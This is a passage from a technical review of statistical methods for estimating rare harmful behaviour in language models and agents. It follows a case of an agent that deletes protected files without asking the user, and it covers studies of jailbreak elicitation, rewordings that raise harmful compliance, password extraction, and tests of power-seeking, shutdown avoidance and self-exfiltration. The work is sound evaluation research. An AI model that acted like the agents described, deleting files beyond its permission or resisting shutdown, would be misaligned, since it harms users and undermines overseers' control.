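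They propose checking what share of the total weight belongs to the largest single weight, which detects the problem with the coins. But they also describe a case in which this check fails. Suppose the proposal chooses evenly among a million outcomes, while the original distribution puts half of its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly over the others. A sample of 1,000 will almost always miss that one outcome. All the weights in the sample will then be equal, so every check based on them will look perfect, but the estimated total probability will be one half instead of 1.

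In that case the error shows up in the average weight of all samples, which should be 1. But this check is useless for a rare event. If the proposal misses every clean-up script that causes a forbidden deletion, the average weight falls short of 1 by less than 4 in a million.

A very low estimate can be a sign that the altered model missed likelier harmful outputs. For one harmful request to Microsoft's Phi-4, Angell and colleagues' method gave a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹². The altered model must have produced harmful answers that Phi-4 would almost never write. Phi-4 may be that safe on this request, or it may have likelier harmful answers that the altered model did not produce. Angell and colleagues' 10,000-sample reference cannot distinguish between these explanations.

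The engineers can reduce the risk by using several proposals, for example one trained toward delete commands and another toward clean-up scripts. They can also take some runs from the original model. If one run in ten comes from the original, and they compute the weights for the combined distribution, no weight can exceed 10, however long the output. This prevents extreme overestimates, but it doesn't make an overlooked kind of deletion easier to find, because such a deletion would still appear in those runs only at its natural rate.

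The most direct test uses deletions that did not come from the proposal, such as the incident itself. If the engineers have the incident's full record, they can compute how likely the altered model was to write the same output and compare the incident's weight with those of the sampled deletions. A much larger weight would suggest that the proposal covers this kind of deletion poorly. One output is weak evidence, since weights vary even under a good proposal, but about 50,000 ordinary runs of the factual agent would supply ten more. The engineers most need the proposal to estimate the counterfactual agent's probability, but the test is hardest to run there, because collecting ten deletions from that agent would take about 2.5 million runs.

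## Reaching rare outputs through intermediate steps

An altered model has to make a very rare event common in a single jump. The alternative is to get there in stages, each common enough to measure. If an output must pass six stages before the event can happen, and one in ten of the outputs that reach a stage also pass it, the event's probability is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶

With 1,000 independent samples at each stage, the relative standard error is about 9.5% for each factor and about 23% for their product. This takes 6,000 samples in total, while naive sampling would need about 18.5 million for the same precision. Parulekar and Liu used such a product to search activation space, but the same approach also works on complete outputs.

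Suppose the counterfactual agent deletes protected files only through clean-up scripts. It writes such a script in 1 run in 100, 1 in 50 of those scripts covers the protected folder, and in 1 in 50 of those cases the agent runs the script without asking the user. Multiplying these rates gives 4 in a million, as before. This is correct only if every deletion passes through all three stages. If the agent also deleted some files with direct commands, the product would miss those deletions.

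As in activation space, the samples for each later stage are varied copies of the few outputs that passed the earlier stages. The copies share much of their text, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 independent samples, and the 23% above is optimistic.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses steps of probability 0.1 to estimate how often a model's response runs to an extreme length. A program generates each random prompt by drawing 200 Gaussian numbers and converting them into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small open model. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 responses had at least 878 tokens each. The program kept the 100 prompts behind them and changed their numbers slightly to make 900 new prompts, rejecting any whose response fell below 878 tokens. Repeating this gave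 thresholds of 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last group, 33.5% of responses reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000. The estimate took 3,700 runs. Naive sampling with the same number of runs would produce about one such response on average.

Eshra and colleagues checked four of their other estimates against direct sampling. In each case, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval of the direct count, but they do not claim accuracy for probabilities much lower than those they checked. The estimates also do not measure how often these outputs occur with real users. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100.

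Length is also an unusually convenient score, because every response has a length and a response that has reached 8,000 tokens is clearly closer to 20,000 than a shorter one. There is no such obvious measure of how close an agent's run is to a deletion.

### Rewriting whole outputs

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, hold the prompt fixed and take a random walk through complete outputs. They use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, as MHIS does for inputs. Let s(o) be a score for output o, and b a number that sets how strongly the walk favors high scores. The walk samples from a tilted version of the model's distribution:

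g_b(o) = f(o) · exp(b · s(o)) / Z_b

At each step, the program cuts the current output at a random point and has the original model write a new ending. It always accepts the new output if the score has risen, and otherwise accepts it with probability exp(b · (new score − old score)). The model's probabilities cancel out of this rule, so the method needs only a model that will continue a given text, without access to its logits or activations.

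The intermediate steps are increasing values of b. The constant Z_b is unknown except at b = 0, the original model, where it is 1. If the distributions for two neighboring values of b overlap, we can estimate the ratio of their constants from samples. Multiplying these ratios, starting from b = 0, gives the constant for the most strongly tilted distribution. Dorman and colleagues use a technique from computational chemistry that estimates all the constants together and combines all the samples into one estimate.

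The experiments used TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. Each output was a 100-token continuation of a story about a forest. The two scores were a readability index, which estimates the age needed to understand a text, and the log probability of the output. The tilted sampling used ten strengths of tilt in each direction and about 8 million steps. The baseline was 4.2 million ordinary outputs, which required generating about as many tokens as the tilted sampling.

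The tilted samples reached parts of both distributions orders of magnitude rarer than anything in the ordinary sample. Many of the outputs rated hardest to read were a single syllable repeated dozens of times. The index treats such a string as a very long word, and the model assigns it a surprisingly high probability.

The rarest estimates are much less certain. Doubling the length of the walks changed some of them by nearly 100%, so Dorman and colleagues describe these estimates as probably the right order of magnitude. Strongly tilted walks often got stuck on one repetitive output, because almost any new ending scored lower. No ordinary sample was large enough to check the far tails.

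Yang and colleagues ran the method on events whose probabilities they had measured precisely. It gave estimates for moderately rare events, but below about 10⁻⁵ it never produced the event. They attribute this to the walk's small changes, which make it hard to reach outputs unlike the current one. The method competes with their own, but Dorman and colleagues describe a similar weakness. The walk rarely changes the beginning of an output, because doing so discards nearly everything that gave the output its high score. This is a serious drawback if an agent's first decisions determine whether it later deletes a file.

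### Copying promising partial outputs

Instead of rewriting finished outputs, a program can intervene while the model is still writing. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, generate many outputs side by side. After each token, a learned "twist function" ψ judges how promising each partial output is. The program then copies the promising ones and drops others at random, in proportion to the weight

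w_t = [f(o_t | earlier tokens) / g(o_t | earlier tokens)] · ψ_t / ψ_(t−1)

Here g is the model that writes the tokens. If g is the original model, the first ratio is 1, and an output whose ψ has just risen from 0.001 to 0.01 gets a weight of 10. The estimate is the product of the average weights at each step. It is correct on average for any twist functions, because the last step replaces ψ with whether the event actually happened. Bad twist functions only make the estimate more variable. But training good ones for a yes-or-no event requires examples of that event, as activation steering does.

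Zhao and colleagues also offer a way to check whether the method has missed some kinds of output. Ordinary runs give a log probability that is too low on average. Adding one exact sample of the event gives a second figure that is too high on average, and the gap between the two is an upper limit on how far the sampled outputs are from the true range of event outputs. The engineers could use this check on the factual agent because, with the query held fixed, the recorded incident is an exact sample, though the result would be noisy with only one. The counterfactual agent has no recorded incident to use.

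Weighted ensemble sampling, which comes from simulations of molecules, dispenses with the training. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted it as follows. (Zixuan Liu, the first author, is not the Liu who worked with Parulekar.)

1. Start N outputs, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the original model extend each one to the next checkpoint.
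3. Sort the partial outputs into groups that seem about equally likely to end in the event.
4. Within each group, draw a new set at random in proportion to weight, so that every group ends up with about the same number of outputs. Divide the group's total weight equally among them.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the outputs are complete, then add up the weights of those that contain the event.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial outputs look promising, with a total weight of 0.01. After the fourth step there are 500 copies of them, each with a weight of 0.00002. If 5% of the copies produce the event, the estimate is 25 × 0.00002 = 0.0005. Without copying, the 10 originals would most likely not have produced the event at all.

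The estimate is right on average for any grouping. The original model writes every token, so the estimate needs no product of token ratios, which could grow out of control in long outputs. All 500 copies descend from just 10 beginnings, though, and those may be unrepresentative.

The grouping determines how well this works. Liu and colleagues found that a toxicity score gives little information about the first few words of a story, so they grouped early partial outputs by the model's activations and later ones by the score. Their main test used TinyStories-33M and a prompt for which about 1.24 stories in 100,000 were toxic. Every method had a budget of 14,336 samples, and they repeated each estimate about 40 times. In the table, the row for naive sampling is calculated from the reference probability. The last column is the variance of naive sampling divided by that of the method. Liu and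 colleagues report this figure for their own versions, and the other two are calculated with the same formula.

| Method | Average estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation (× 10⁻⁵) | Estimates of zero | Efficiency relative to naive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% | 1 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.3 | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.7 | 10.9% | 0.6 |
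| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.0 | 91.2% | 0.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 1.86 | 4.8 | 5.9% | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.9% | 2.2 |

The reference probability has a standard error of 28%, because it comes from about a million runs with roughly 13 toxic stories. The spread of the estimates is therefore more informative than how close their averages are to the reference, which Liu and colleagues emphasize. The best version was only about twice as efficient as naive sampling, and the standard deviation of its estimates was larger than the probability being estimated. It nearly always returned an estimate above zero, whereas naive sampling would return zero five times out of six. However, the version in the last row is one of several combinations of layer and switching point that Liu and colleagues tried, and an investigator without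 a reference probability could not tell which was best.

They also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per estimate and five repetitions. Weighted ensemble sampling came closest to the reference in all three categories they highlight. For requests about illegal goods, where the reference was 0.25%, it gave 0.31% on average, while Angell and colleagues' method gave 0.57% and twisted sequential Monte Carlo found no harmful answers. But the events in this test were not very rare. The references in the other two categories were 2.6% and 3.8%, so 1,024 ordinary samples would contain about 27 and 39 harmful answers, enough for a decent estimate by counting.

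Weighted ensemble has a more distinctive advantage when the definition of the event changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another prompt, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000, and recalculated every estimate from the existing samples. The two methods that target a particular event gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had concentrated on the original, narrower event. Weighted ensemble estimates that used activations were within about 2% of the new reference. This could matter in a dispute over an incident, for instance if a regulator decided that overwriting a protected file counts as deleting it.

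To use the method on an agent, the engineers would have to give each copied run its own copy of the computer's state as well as the text, because the agent may have edited files and started programs by the middle of a run.

### Extending a trend from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri, researchers at MIT and the AI company Goodfire, use a series of models as the intermediate steps. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, they combine the model they want to measure with a variant that misbehaves often. Their model was Qwen 3 4B, and the variant was a copy with its tendency to refuse requests removed. At every token, the program blends the two models' logits:

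blended logits = α · original + (1 − α) · variant

At α = 1 this is the original model and at α = 0 the variant. Logit path extrapolation then estimates the probability that the original model complies with a given harmful request:

1. Starting at α = 0.95, lower α in steps of 0.05, with 10 runs at each value, until the blended model complies at least half the time.
2. Go back toward α = 1 with more runs at each value (13 to 100), and stop when none of them complies.
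3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, and extend it to α = 1.

If the blended model complies 30% of the time at α = 0.4 and 3% of the time at α = 0.6, the line reaches 0.03% at α = 1. This estimate relies on the trend continuing between 0.6 and 1, where the method takes no measurements.

Pernice and Aranguri found the straight line by experiment, but it should also appear in the simple case where a single token decides between complying and refusing. Blending the logits then changes the log odds of complying by the same amount for each equal step in α. When compliance is rare, its log odds and log probability are almost equal, so the log probability also falls in a nearly straight line.

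The same reasoning suggests how extrapolating the line could fail. Suppose the original model has a second way of complying, which removing refusals does not affect and which happens in 0.1% of runs at every α. This would barely change the measured rates of 30% and 3%, but it would make the true rate at α = 1 0.13%, about four times the extrapolated 0.03%. Whenever several routes lead to the event and each follows its own straight line, the total curves upward, so a line fitted where the event is common underestimates the rate where it is rare.

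Small samples add another error, which grows with the distance of the extrapolation. If 100 runs at α = 0.6 happened to contain five compliant answers instead of three, extending a line through the points at the same two α values would give an estimate 4.6 times as high.

Pernice and Aranguri ran Qwen 3 4B 100,000 times on each of 200 harmful requests. They took the requests the model had never complied with in 100 runs and split them into those with at least one compliant answer in the 100,000 runs and those with none. They then measured how often a method gave a higher estimate to a random request from the first group than to a random one from the second. Logit path extrapolation separated the two groups as well as naive sampling did, while using up to 30 times fewer runs.

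This test scores only the ranking of the requests, so the result would be the same if every estimate were a thousand times too high. Pernice and Aranguri report no overall figure for how far their estimates are from the measured rates, so the 30-fold saving applies only to finding the riskier requests. The estimated probabilities could still be far off, which matters to an investigator who needs p1 and p0 for one incident.

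Their method also beat importance sampling in this test, but only a simple version in which the variant wrote the whole reply. That version lacked the tuning that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights stable.

### Finding something to measure before the event

Logit path extrapolation does not need a score, but it needs a variant of the model in which the event is common. For harmful requests, developers often have one, such as a version from before safety training. For the file-deleting agent, the engineers would probably have to train a model to delete protected files, and that model might delete them in ways that neither of their two agents would.

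The other methods need a score that rises before the event occurs. The judge's verdict doesn't work because it stays at "no" until the file is gone. Dorman and colleagues explain that a yes-or-no score can't guide their walk toward the event, and they suggest using a related quantity that varies smoothly, such as a count of words that suggest unsafe text. Yang and colleagues describe the ideal score as the probability that the event will eventually happen given the output so far. Before the first token, this score equals the probability the investigator is trying to estimate, so calculating it exactly would require already having solved the problem.

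The engineers could use a rough substitute, such as the number of protected files that the agent's planned commands would affect. With weighted ensemble sampling, a poor substitute would not bias the estimate but could make the estimate useless in practice. When Liu and colleagues used random groups, their estimates were zero nine times out of ten. A substitute designed around the recorded incident could also miss other kinds of deletion by the counterfactual agent, which would inflate the risk ratio.

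Some deletions may happen without warning. For example, an agent might write an ordinary clean-up script in which one wrong token in a folder name makes it remove a protected file. Nothing in the run is unusual before that token. No score can divide such an event into stages, because all of its rarity comes from one token. Importance sampling can still help if the engineers alter the model only while it writes folder names.

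## Forecasting from a small set of queries to a large deployment

Most methods that work on a model's outputs hold the query fixed, but p1 and p0 are averages over all queries, including rare ones. If one query in 10,000 is of a certain kind, a sample of 1,000 queries will probably include none of that kind, but a million queries would include about a hundred. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to use a small sample of queries to estimate how risky the riskiest queries in a much larger deployment will be.

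### A line through the ten riskiest queries

Their Gumbel-tail method works as follows:

1. Draw m queries at random from the distribution expected in deployment (100 to 1,000 in most of their tests).
2. Measure the elicitation probability e of each query.
3. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln e), which is higher for riskier queries.
4. Take the ten highest scores and pair each with the natural logarithm of its rank fraction, which is about 1/m for the highest score, 2/m for the second highest, and so on.
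5. Fit a straight line through the ten points, ln(fraction) = aψ + b, and extend it to smaller fractions.

The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n reaches. Setting the fraction to 1/n gives −ln n = aQ(n) + b, and therefore

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The forecast probability is then exp(−exp(−Q(n))). The formula in the paper has the wrong sign for b.

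Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so the line through them has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. For 100,000 queries, the line gives a score of −1.41, or a probability of about 0.017. With the printed sign, the probability would be 0.996. Each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third, so the probability goes from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, then to 10⁻²·⁶⁷ and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸.

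The double logarithm keeps the forecast below 1. A straight line through the logarithms of the probabilities would instead give 10⁻² for 10,000 queries, 1 for 100,000 and an impossible value above 1 for a million.

Small differences in the sample can change the forecast a lot. If the riskiest of the 1,000 queries had a probability of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.00034, about 50 times lower. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it more stable, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts still depend on which queries are in the sample.

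### Why the line might be straight

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. One of its main theorems covers the highest of n independent values as n grows. Under fairly general conditions, its distribution approaches one of three types, and one of these is the Gumbel distribution. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and spread β, the probability of exceeding x is

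1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β))

When x is large, the inner exponential is a tiny number ε, and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε. The logarithm of the probability is then about −x/β + μ/β, which is linear in x. If the highest of many scores follows a Gumbel distribution, the upper tail of the individual scores has approximately this shape too.

The theorem does not determine which of the three types applies. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with the training of language models, in which the average error, a negative log probability, falls roughly as a power law in the computation used. Picking the riskiest of n queries is also a kind of optimization, so −ln e for the riskiest query might fall with n in the same way. This analogy is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't show that the method should work.

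Even a tail of the right type has to stay nearly straight all the way out to the size of the deployment, as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. Gaussian scores are of the Gumbel type, but their tail bends. One value in 100 from a standard Gaussian exceeds 2.33, and one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09. A line through these two points reaches 4.62 at one in 100,000, where the true value is 4.26. A forecast of 4.62 would be right for a deployment about five times larger.

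Pernice and Aranguri point out that, because each score belongs to a different prompt, the line may describe how harmfulness varies across a set of prompts more than how a model's outputs vary in a given situation. This is not an error in the method, since p1 and p0 also depend on the queries, but it means that each fitted line is specific to both a model and a set of queries. The engineers investigating the file deletion would therefore have to fit a separate line for each version of their agent, preferably using the same queries for both.

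### Three forecasts and their ratios

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities.

Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Its forecast is the probability at Q(n), which is 0.017 for 100,000 queries in the example.

Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold. Forecasting it means reading the line in the other direction, from a score to a fraction. In the example, the elicitation probability is above 0.1 for one query in 2.6 million and above 0.5 for one in 2.4 billion.

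Aggregate risk is the probability that the event happens at least once when the model answers each of n queries once:

aggregate risk = 1 − product over queries i of (1 − e(x_i))

To forecast it, a program simulates n queries. It takes the elicitation probabilities for the riskiest 1/m of queries from the line and the rest from the measured sample.

Only some of these can go into a risk ratio. Suppose one query in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.2 under the factual agent, and one in 50,000 has the same probability under the counterfactual agent, while all other queries are safe. These numbers give the usual p1 of 2 in 10,000 and p0 of 4 in a million, so the true risk ratio is 50. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, perfect forecasts would be:

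| Forecast | Factual agent | Counterfactual agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Behavior frequency (threshold 0.1) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 50 |
| Aggregate risk | nearly 100% | 33% | 3 |

Worst-query risk is unsuitable because it is the probability for a single extreme query, regardless of how common such queries are. The two agents' worst queries may also differ.

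The ratio of behavior frequencies is valid, but it compares the probabilities of a different event, in which a user sends a query on which the agent deletes a protected file more than 10% of the time. The two ratios agree here because all the risky queries have the same elicitation probability. If every query had an elicitation probability of 0.0002 under one agent and 0.000004 under the other, both behavior frequencies would be zero. At temperature 0, the two events are the same because every elicitation probability is 0 or 1.

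The ratio of aggregate risks is also a valid way to tell whether the late training stage made a deletion somewhere in the deployment more likely, but it shrinks toward 1 as the deployment grows. The engineers can estimate the probability per run from the same simulation. If queries arrive independently, each has the same chance p of producing the event before its content is known, as *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) explains for jailbreak attempts. Aggregate risk is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of queries and p is the average of the simulated elicitation probabilities. The formula fails if the queries are related, for instance if one user keeps retrying the same request.

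This average depends heavily on the extended part of the line. In the worked example, the average is about 1.3 in a million. Queries rarer than one in 1,000 contribute more than 90% of it, and those rarer than one in 100,000 contribute more than a quarter.

### Tests on misuse and misaligned actions

The first set of tests concerned misuse. Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and, for each one, had a version of Claude without safety training write 100,000 queries meant to extract information about making or handling it. They measured how likely four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the versions of both before safety training) were to respond with a specific harmful sentence. To measure behavior frequency, they used the probability of a single keyword in that sentence, given the words before it, because the probability of the whole sentence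 rarely reached any threshold worth testing. A model can compute both probabilities in one pass, without sampling.

The second set covered misaligned actions, using 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying the model's own weights or other important information elsewhere. Each question had one misaligned answer and one acceptable answer. The questions stayed fixed, and the "queries" were about 100,000 system prompts that set up Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an assistant in various fields and with various personalities. The elicitation probability was the probability of the misaligned answer. The threshold for behavior frequency was 0.5, above which a model at temperature 0 would choose that answer.

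For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to all the scores in the sample, which assumes that −ln e has a log-normal distribution. This baseline predicts extreme scores from the average and spread of ordinary queries' scores. The table gives mean log errors for samples of 1,000 queries, with ranges covering deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

| Test | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
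|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.2–1.5 | 2.0–2.5 |
| Misuse, behavior frequency | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 0.04–0.05 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Misaligned actions, behavior frequency | 1.03 | 5.01 |

The Gumbel-tail method was more accurate than the baseline in every row. Its error of 0.76 corresponds to a factor of about six, and its error of 1.03 to a factor of about 11. Averaged over all sample sizes, its error for the frequency of misaligned actions was 1.05. The baseline's forecast frequencies were off by factors of 10,000 or more.

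The baseline does much worse on frequencies because a small error in the score becomes a large error in the fraction. On the line in the worked example, lowering a score by 0.41 only changes an elicitation probability from 0.5 to 0.35, but the same shift makes queries with probabilities above 0.5 ten times rarer. This matters for attribution because the Gumbel-tail method can have the same problem. Its forecast can look accurate for the worst query and still be far off for the frequency.

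The very small errors for the worst system prompt are less impressive than they look, because no reasonable forecast can be wrong by a large factor when the highest probability is close to 1. This can easily happen with only two possible answers. Among samples in which no system prompt raised the probability of the misaligned answer above 0.5, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline.

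The errors for misuse also varied widely. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of their misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sample and deployment sizes, 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were that close, and the mean log error was 1.7. For the mean to be that high, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for the baseline, so the method tends to overestimate risk.

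Much of the error in the forecast frequencies came from which queries happened to be sampled. When Jones and colleagues averaged the forecasts from many different samples of 1,000 queries, the error for misuse fell from 0.76 to 0.37, which corresponds to being off by a factor of 2.3. Someone with only 1,000 queries can't do this, but the result suggests that more queries would help.

One of their experiments, like attribution, compares two forecasts. A tester with a fixed budget must choose between a cheap Claude model that can write many attack queries and an expensive one that writes fewer but better ones. The forecasts identified the option with the higher worst-query risk in 63% of 223 cases, while always giving the more common answer would have been right in 54%. When the two true risks differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. These results give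 a rough idea of how well a pair of forecasts can identify the higher of two risks, though attribution may be easier because it compares two models on the same queries.

### Fixed sentences and sampled outputs

Counting only a fixed sentence as misbehavior misses answers that give the same dangerous information in other words. No fixed sentence would work for the file-deleting agent, because it can delete a file through many different sequences of commands.

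Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test with sampled outputs. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 10,000 queries per substance, sampled 100 or 500 answers to each, and counted the answers that contained the keyword anywhere. For worst-query risk, the mean log error was 0.17, a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47 when the highest probability in the sample was used as the forecast. For behavior frequency, the error was 0.76, the same as with the fixed keyword. When the highest probability was below 0.5 in the sample but above 0.5 in the deployment, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

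These results are encouraging, but the sampling was feasible only because the riskiest queries had fairly high elicitation probabilities. With 100 answers per query, the smallest nonzero estimate is 0.01, and a query with no harmful answers has no score because the logarithm of zero is undefined. If the riskiest queries for the counterfactual agent had probabilities near 10⁻⁴, measuring them by counting would take at least 10,000 runs per query, or 10 million runs for a sample of 1,000 queries, whereas naive sampling over random queries needs only about 750,000 runs to estimate p0 to within a factor of ten.

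The method therefore saves computation only if measuring the elicitation probabilities requires little of it. Jones and colleagues suggest abandoning queries early when they are clearly not among the riskiest, and using importance sampling over outputs for the rest. Angell and colleagues present their steering method partly as a way to obtain these probabilities.

No test extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues argue that forecasting for billions of queries would only mean extending the fitted line a little further on a logarithmic scale, but nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far. They also drew the sample and the deployment queries from the same distribution in every test, whereas in practice users change what they ask and attackers adapt to the model.

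### When the line is too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum distinguish three main sources of error in the method: chance, curvature in the tail, and kinds of query missing from the sample.

Chance alone tends to make the forecast too high. Even if the tail is straight, the ten points scatter around it. Because of this scatter, fitting the log fractions to the scores and then using the line in reverse, to get a score from a fraction, exaggerates how fast the scores rise. With a sample of 44 queries and a deployment of 891, the average forecast equals the expected highest score among about 2,400 queries. This bias may be one reason Jones and colleagues got more overestimates than underestimates. For a straight tail, the bias is easy to remove, and Schwarzer and Niekum derive the corrections. One correction for these sizes is to read the line at about 2.1 in 891 instead of 1 in 891.

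Curvature can make the forecast too high or too low. Schwarzer and Niekum used conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, to extrapolate five scores, including reply length and a measure of toxicity, from 5,000 prompts to 50,000. The average forecast was too high for four of the five. They think some of these scores have a ceiling, so the true values level off while the extrapolated line keeps rising.

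If the sample lacks a kind of query that causes the misbehavior, the forecast will be too low, and the engineers can't tell this from the sample. Suppose one query in 5,000 makes the agent delete a protected file every time. A sample of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing no such query. The engineers would then fit their line to harmless queries, whose scores may be unrelated to those of the dangerous ones. The chance of missing a kind of query is usually greater for the counterfactual agent. In the example with elicitation probabilities of 0.2, a sample of 1,000 contains no risky queries 37% of the time for the factual agent and 98% of the time for the counterfactual one. The forecast of p0 is then too low and the risk ratio too high.

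Underestimates also occur with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. With samples of 44 prompts, the forecasts were too low for every model at some deployment size. At the worst deployment size for each model, the true highest probability in the median trial was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model, with no consistent trend as models got larger. These errors are larger than is typical, because 44 is a very small sample and each figure is for the deployment size at which the method did worst. But they show that a method that tends to overestimate in one test can underestimate in another.

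Forecasts can be even less accurate when the queries in deployment differ from those in the sample. In another experiment, a model had to keep a password secret from users who tried various tricks to extract it. When the sample and the deployment contained the same mix of tricks, a typical forecast for the most successful prompt was off by a factor of about 60. Schwarzer and Niekum had designed this test so that the sample usually lacked the most dangerous kind of prompt. When the sample contained only the mildest tricks and the deployment contained only the others, the factor rose to about 5,000.

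Checking that the sample resembles the deployment overall does not rule out a large difference in worst-query risk. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two query distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment. For example, adding two dangerous queries to every million barely changes the distribution, but those two queries determine the worst-query risk.

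Their solution is to train the model until its riskiest queries fall on a straight line, rather than change the forecast. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks far less likely. A developer could use such training before releasing a model. It can't help explain an incident that has already happened, because p1 is the probability for the agent as it was when the incident happened.

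The method is most useful when risk rises gradually from one query to the next, because the moderately risky queries in a sample then provide information about the very risky ones outside it. It is unnecessary if every query has an elicitation probability of 0.0002, since the sample average is already the answer. It does not work if one query in 1,000 has a probability of 0.2 and the rest have a probability of zero, because the engineers will not find ten scores to fit a line to.

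### Reworded requests

Even queries that mean the same thing can differ greatly in risk. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make harmful answers more likely, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to every version. Rewording often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. The request with an estimated probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² on Phi-4 had a rewording with an estimate of 0.0015, 300 million times higher. For another request, to Llama-3.1-8B, rewording raised the estimate from about 10⁻⁷ to 0.28.

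The lowest of these estimates may be too low, and picking the highest of 25 favors estimates that are too high by chance. But ordinary sampling confirmed the general effect. Angell and colleagues took 100 of the requests and, for each, sampled 100 answers to the original and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. The table shows how many requests got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Original request | Riskiest rewording |
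|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

An elicitation probability is therefore specific to the exact wording of a query. If the engineers measured it for a paraphrase of the query that led to the deletion, their estimate could be wrong by orders of magnitude. The queries sampled to estimate p1 and p0 should also be users' actual messages, because tidied-up versions may carry a very different risk.

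Although single queries are unpredictable, Angell and colleagues found that a large set of them is informative. They split the 7,725 reworded requests at random, using 30% to predict the worst case among the rest. If F(τ) is the share of the first group with an estimated risk of at most τ, the probability that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if one in 1,000 queries in the first group is above the threshold, a set of 1,000 new queries has a 63% chance of including at least one above it. The predictions were close to the actual results at various thresholds.

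This was an easier test than those of Jones and colleagues, for two reasons. Angell and colleagues did not extend the tail of the measured distribution, so their formula gives a probability of zero for any threshold above the riskiest query in the first group. They also split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. The result shows that the estimates carry over to new wordings of familiar requests, but not necessarily to new requests. Testing them on new requests would require keeping all versions of a request in the same group. The engineers would have to group similar queries in their logs the same way, because many users ask for nearly the same task.

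## Dividing one estimated probability by another

To calculate a risk ratio, the engineers divide p1, the estimated probability for one version of the agent, by p0, the estimate for the other. Both estimates contain errors. Taking logarithms turns the division into subtraction, so the error in the log of the ratio is the error in log p1 minus the error in log p0. The errors therefore partly cancel when they are in the same direction and add up when they are in opposite directions.

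### How the two errors combine

MHIS was the most accurate method on Wu and Hilton's four-layer model. Its estimates were typically off by a factor of about five, which is a standard deviation of 1.68 in natural logarithms. If the errors in p1 and p0 are independent, their variances add, so the error in the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of 1.68 × √2 = 2.37. If these errors are also normally distributed on the log scale, 95% of the estimated ratios fall within a factor of e^(1.96 × 2.37), or about 104, of the true ratio.

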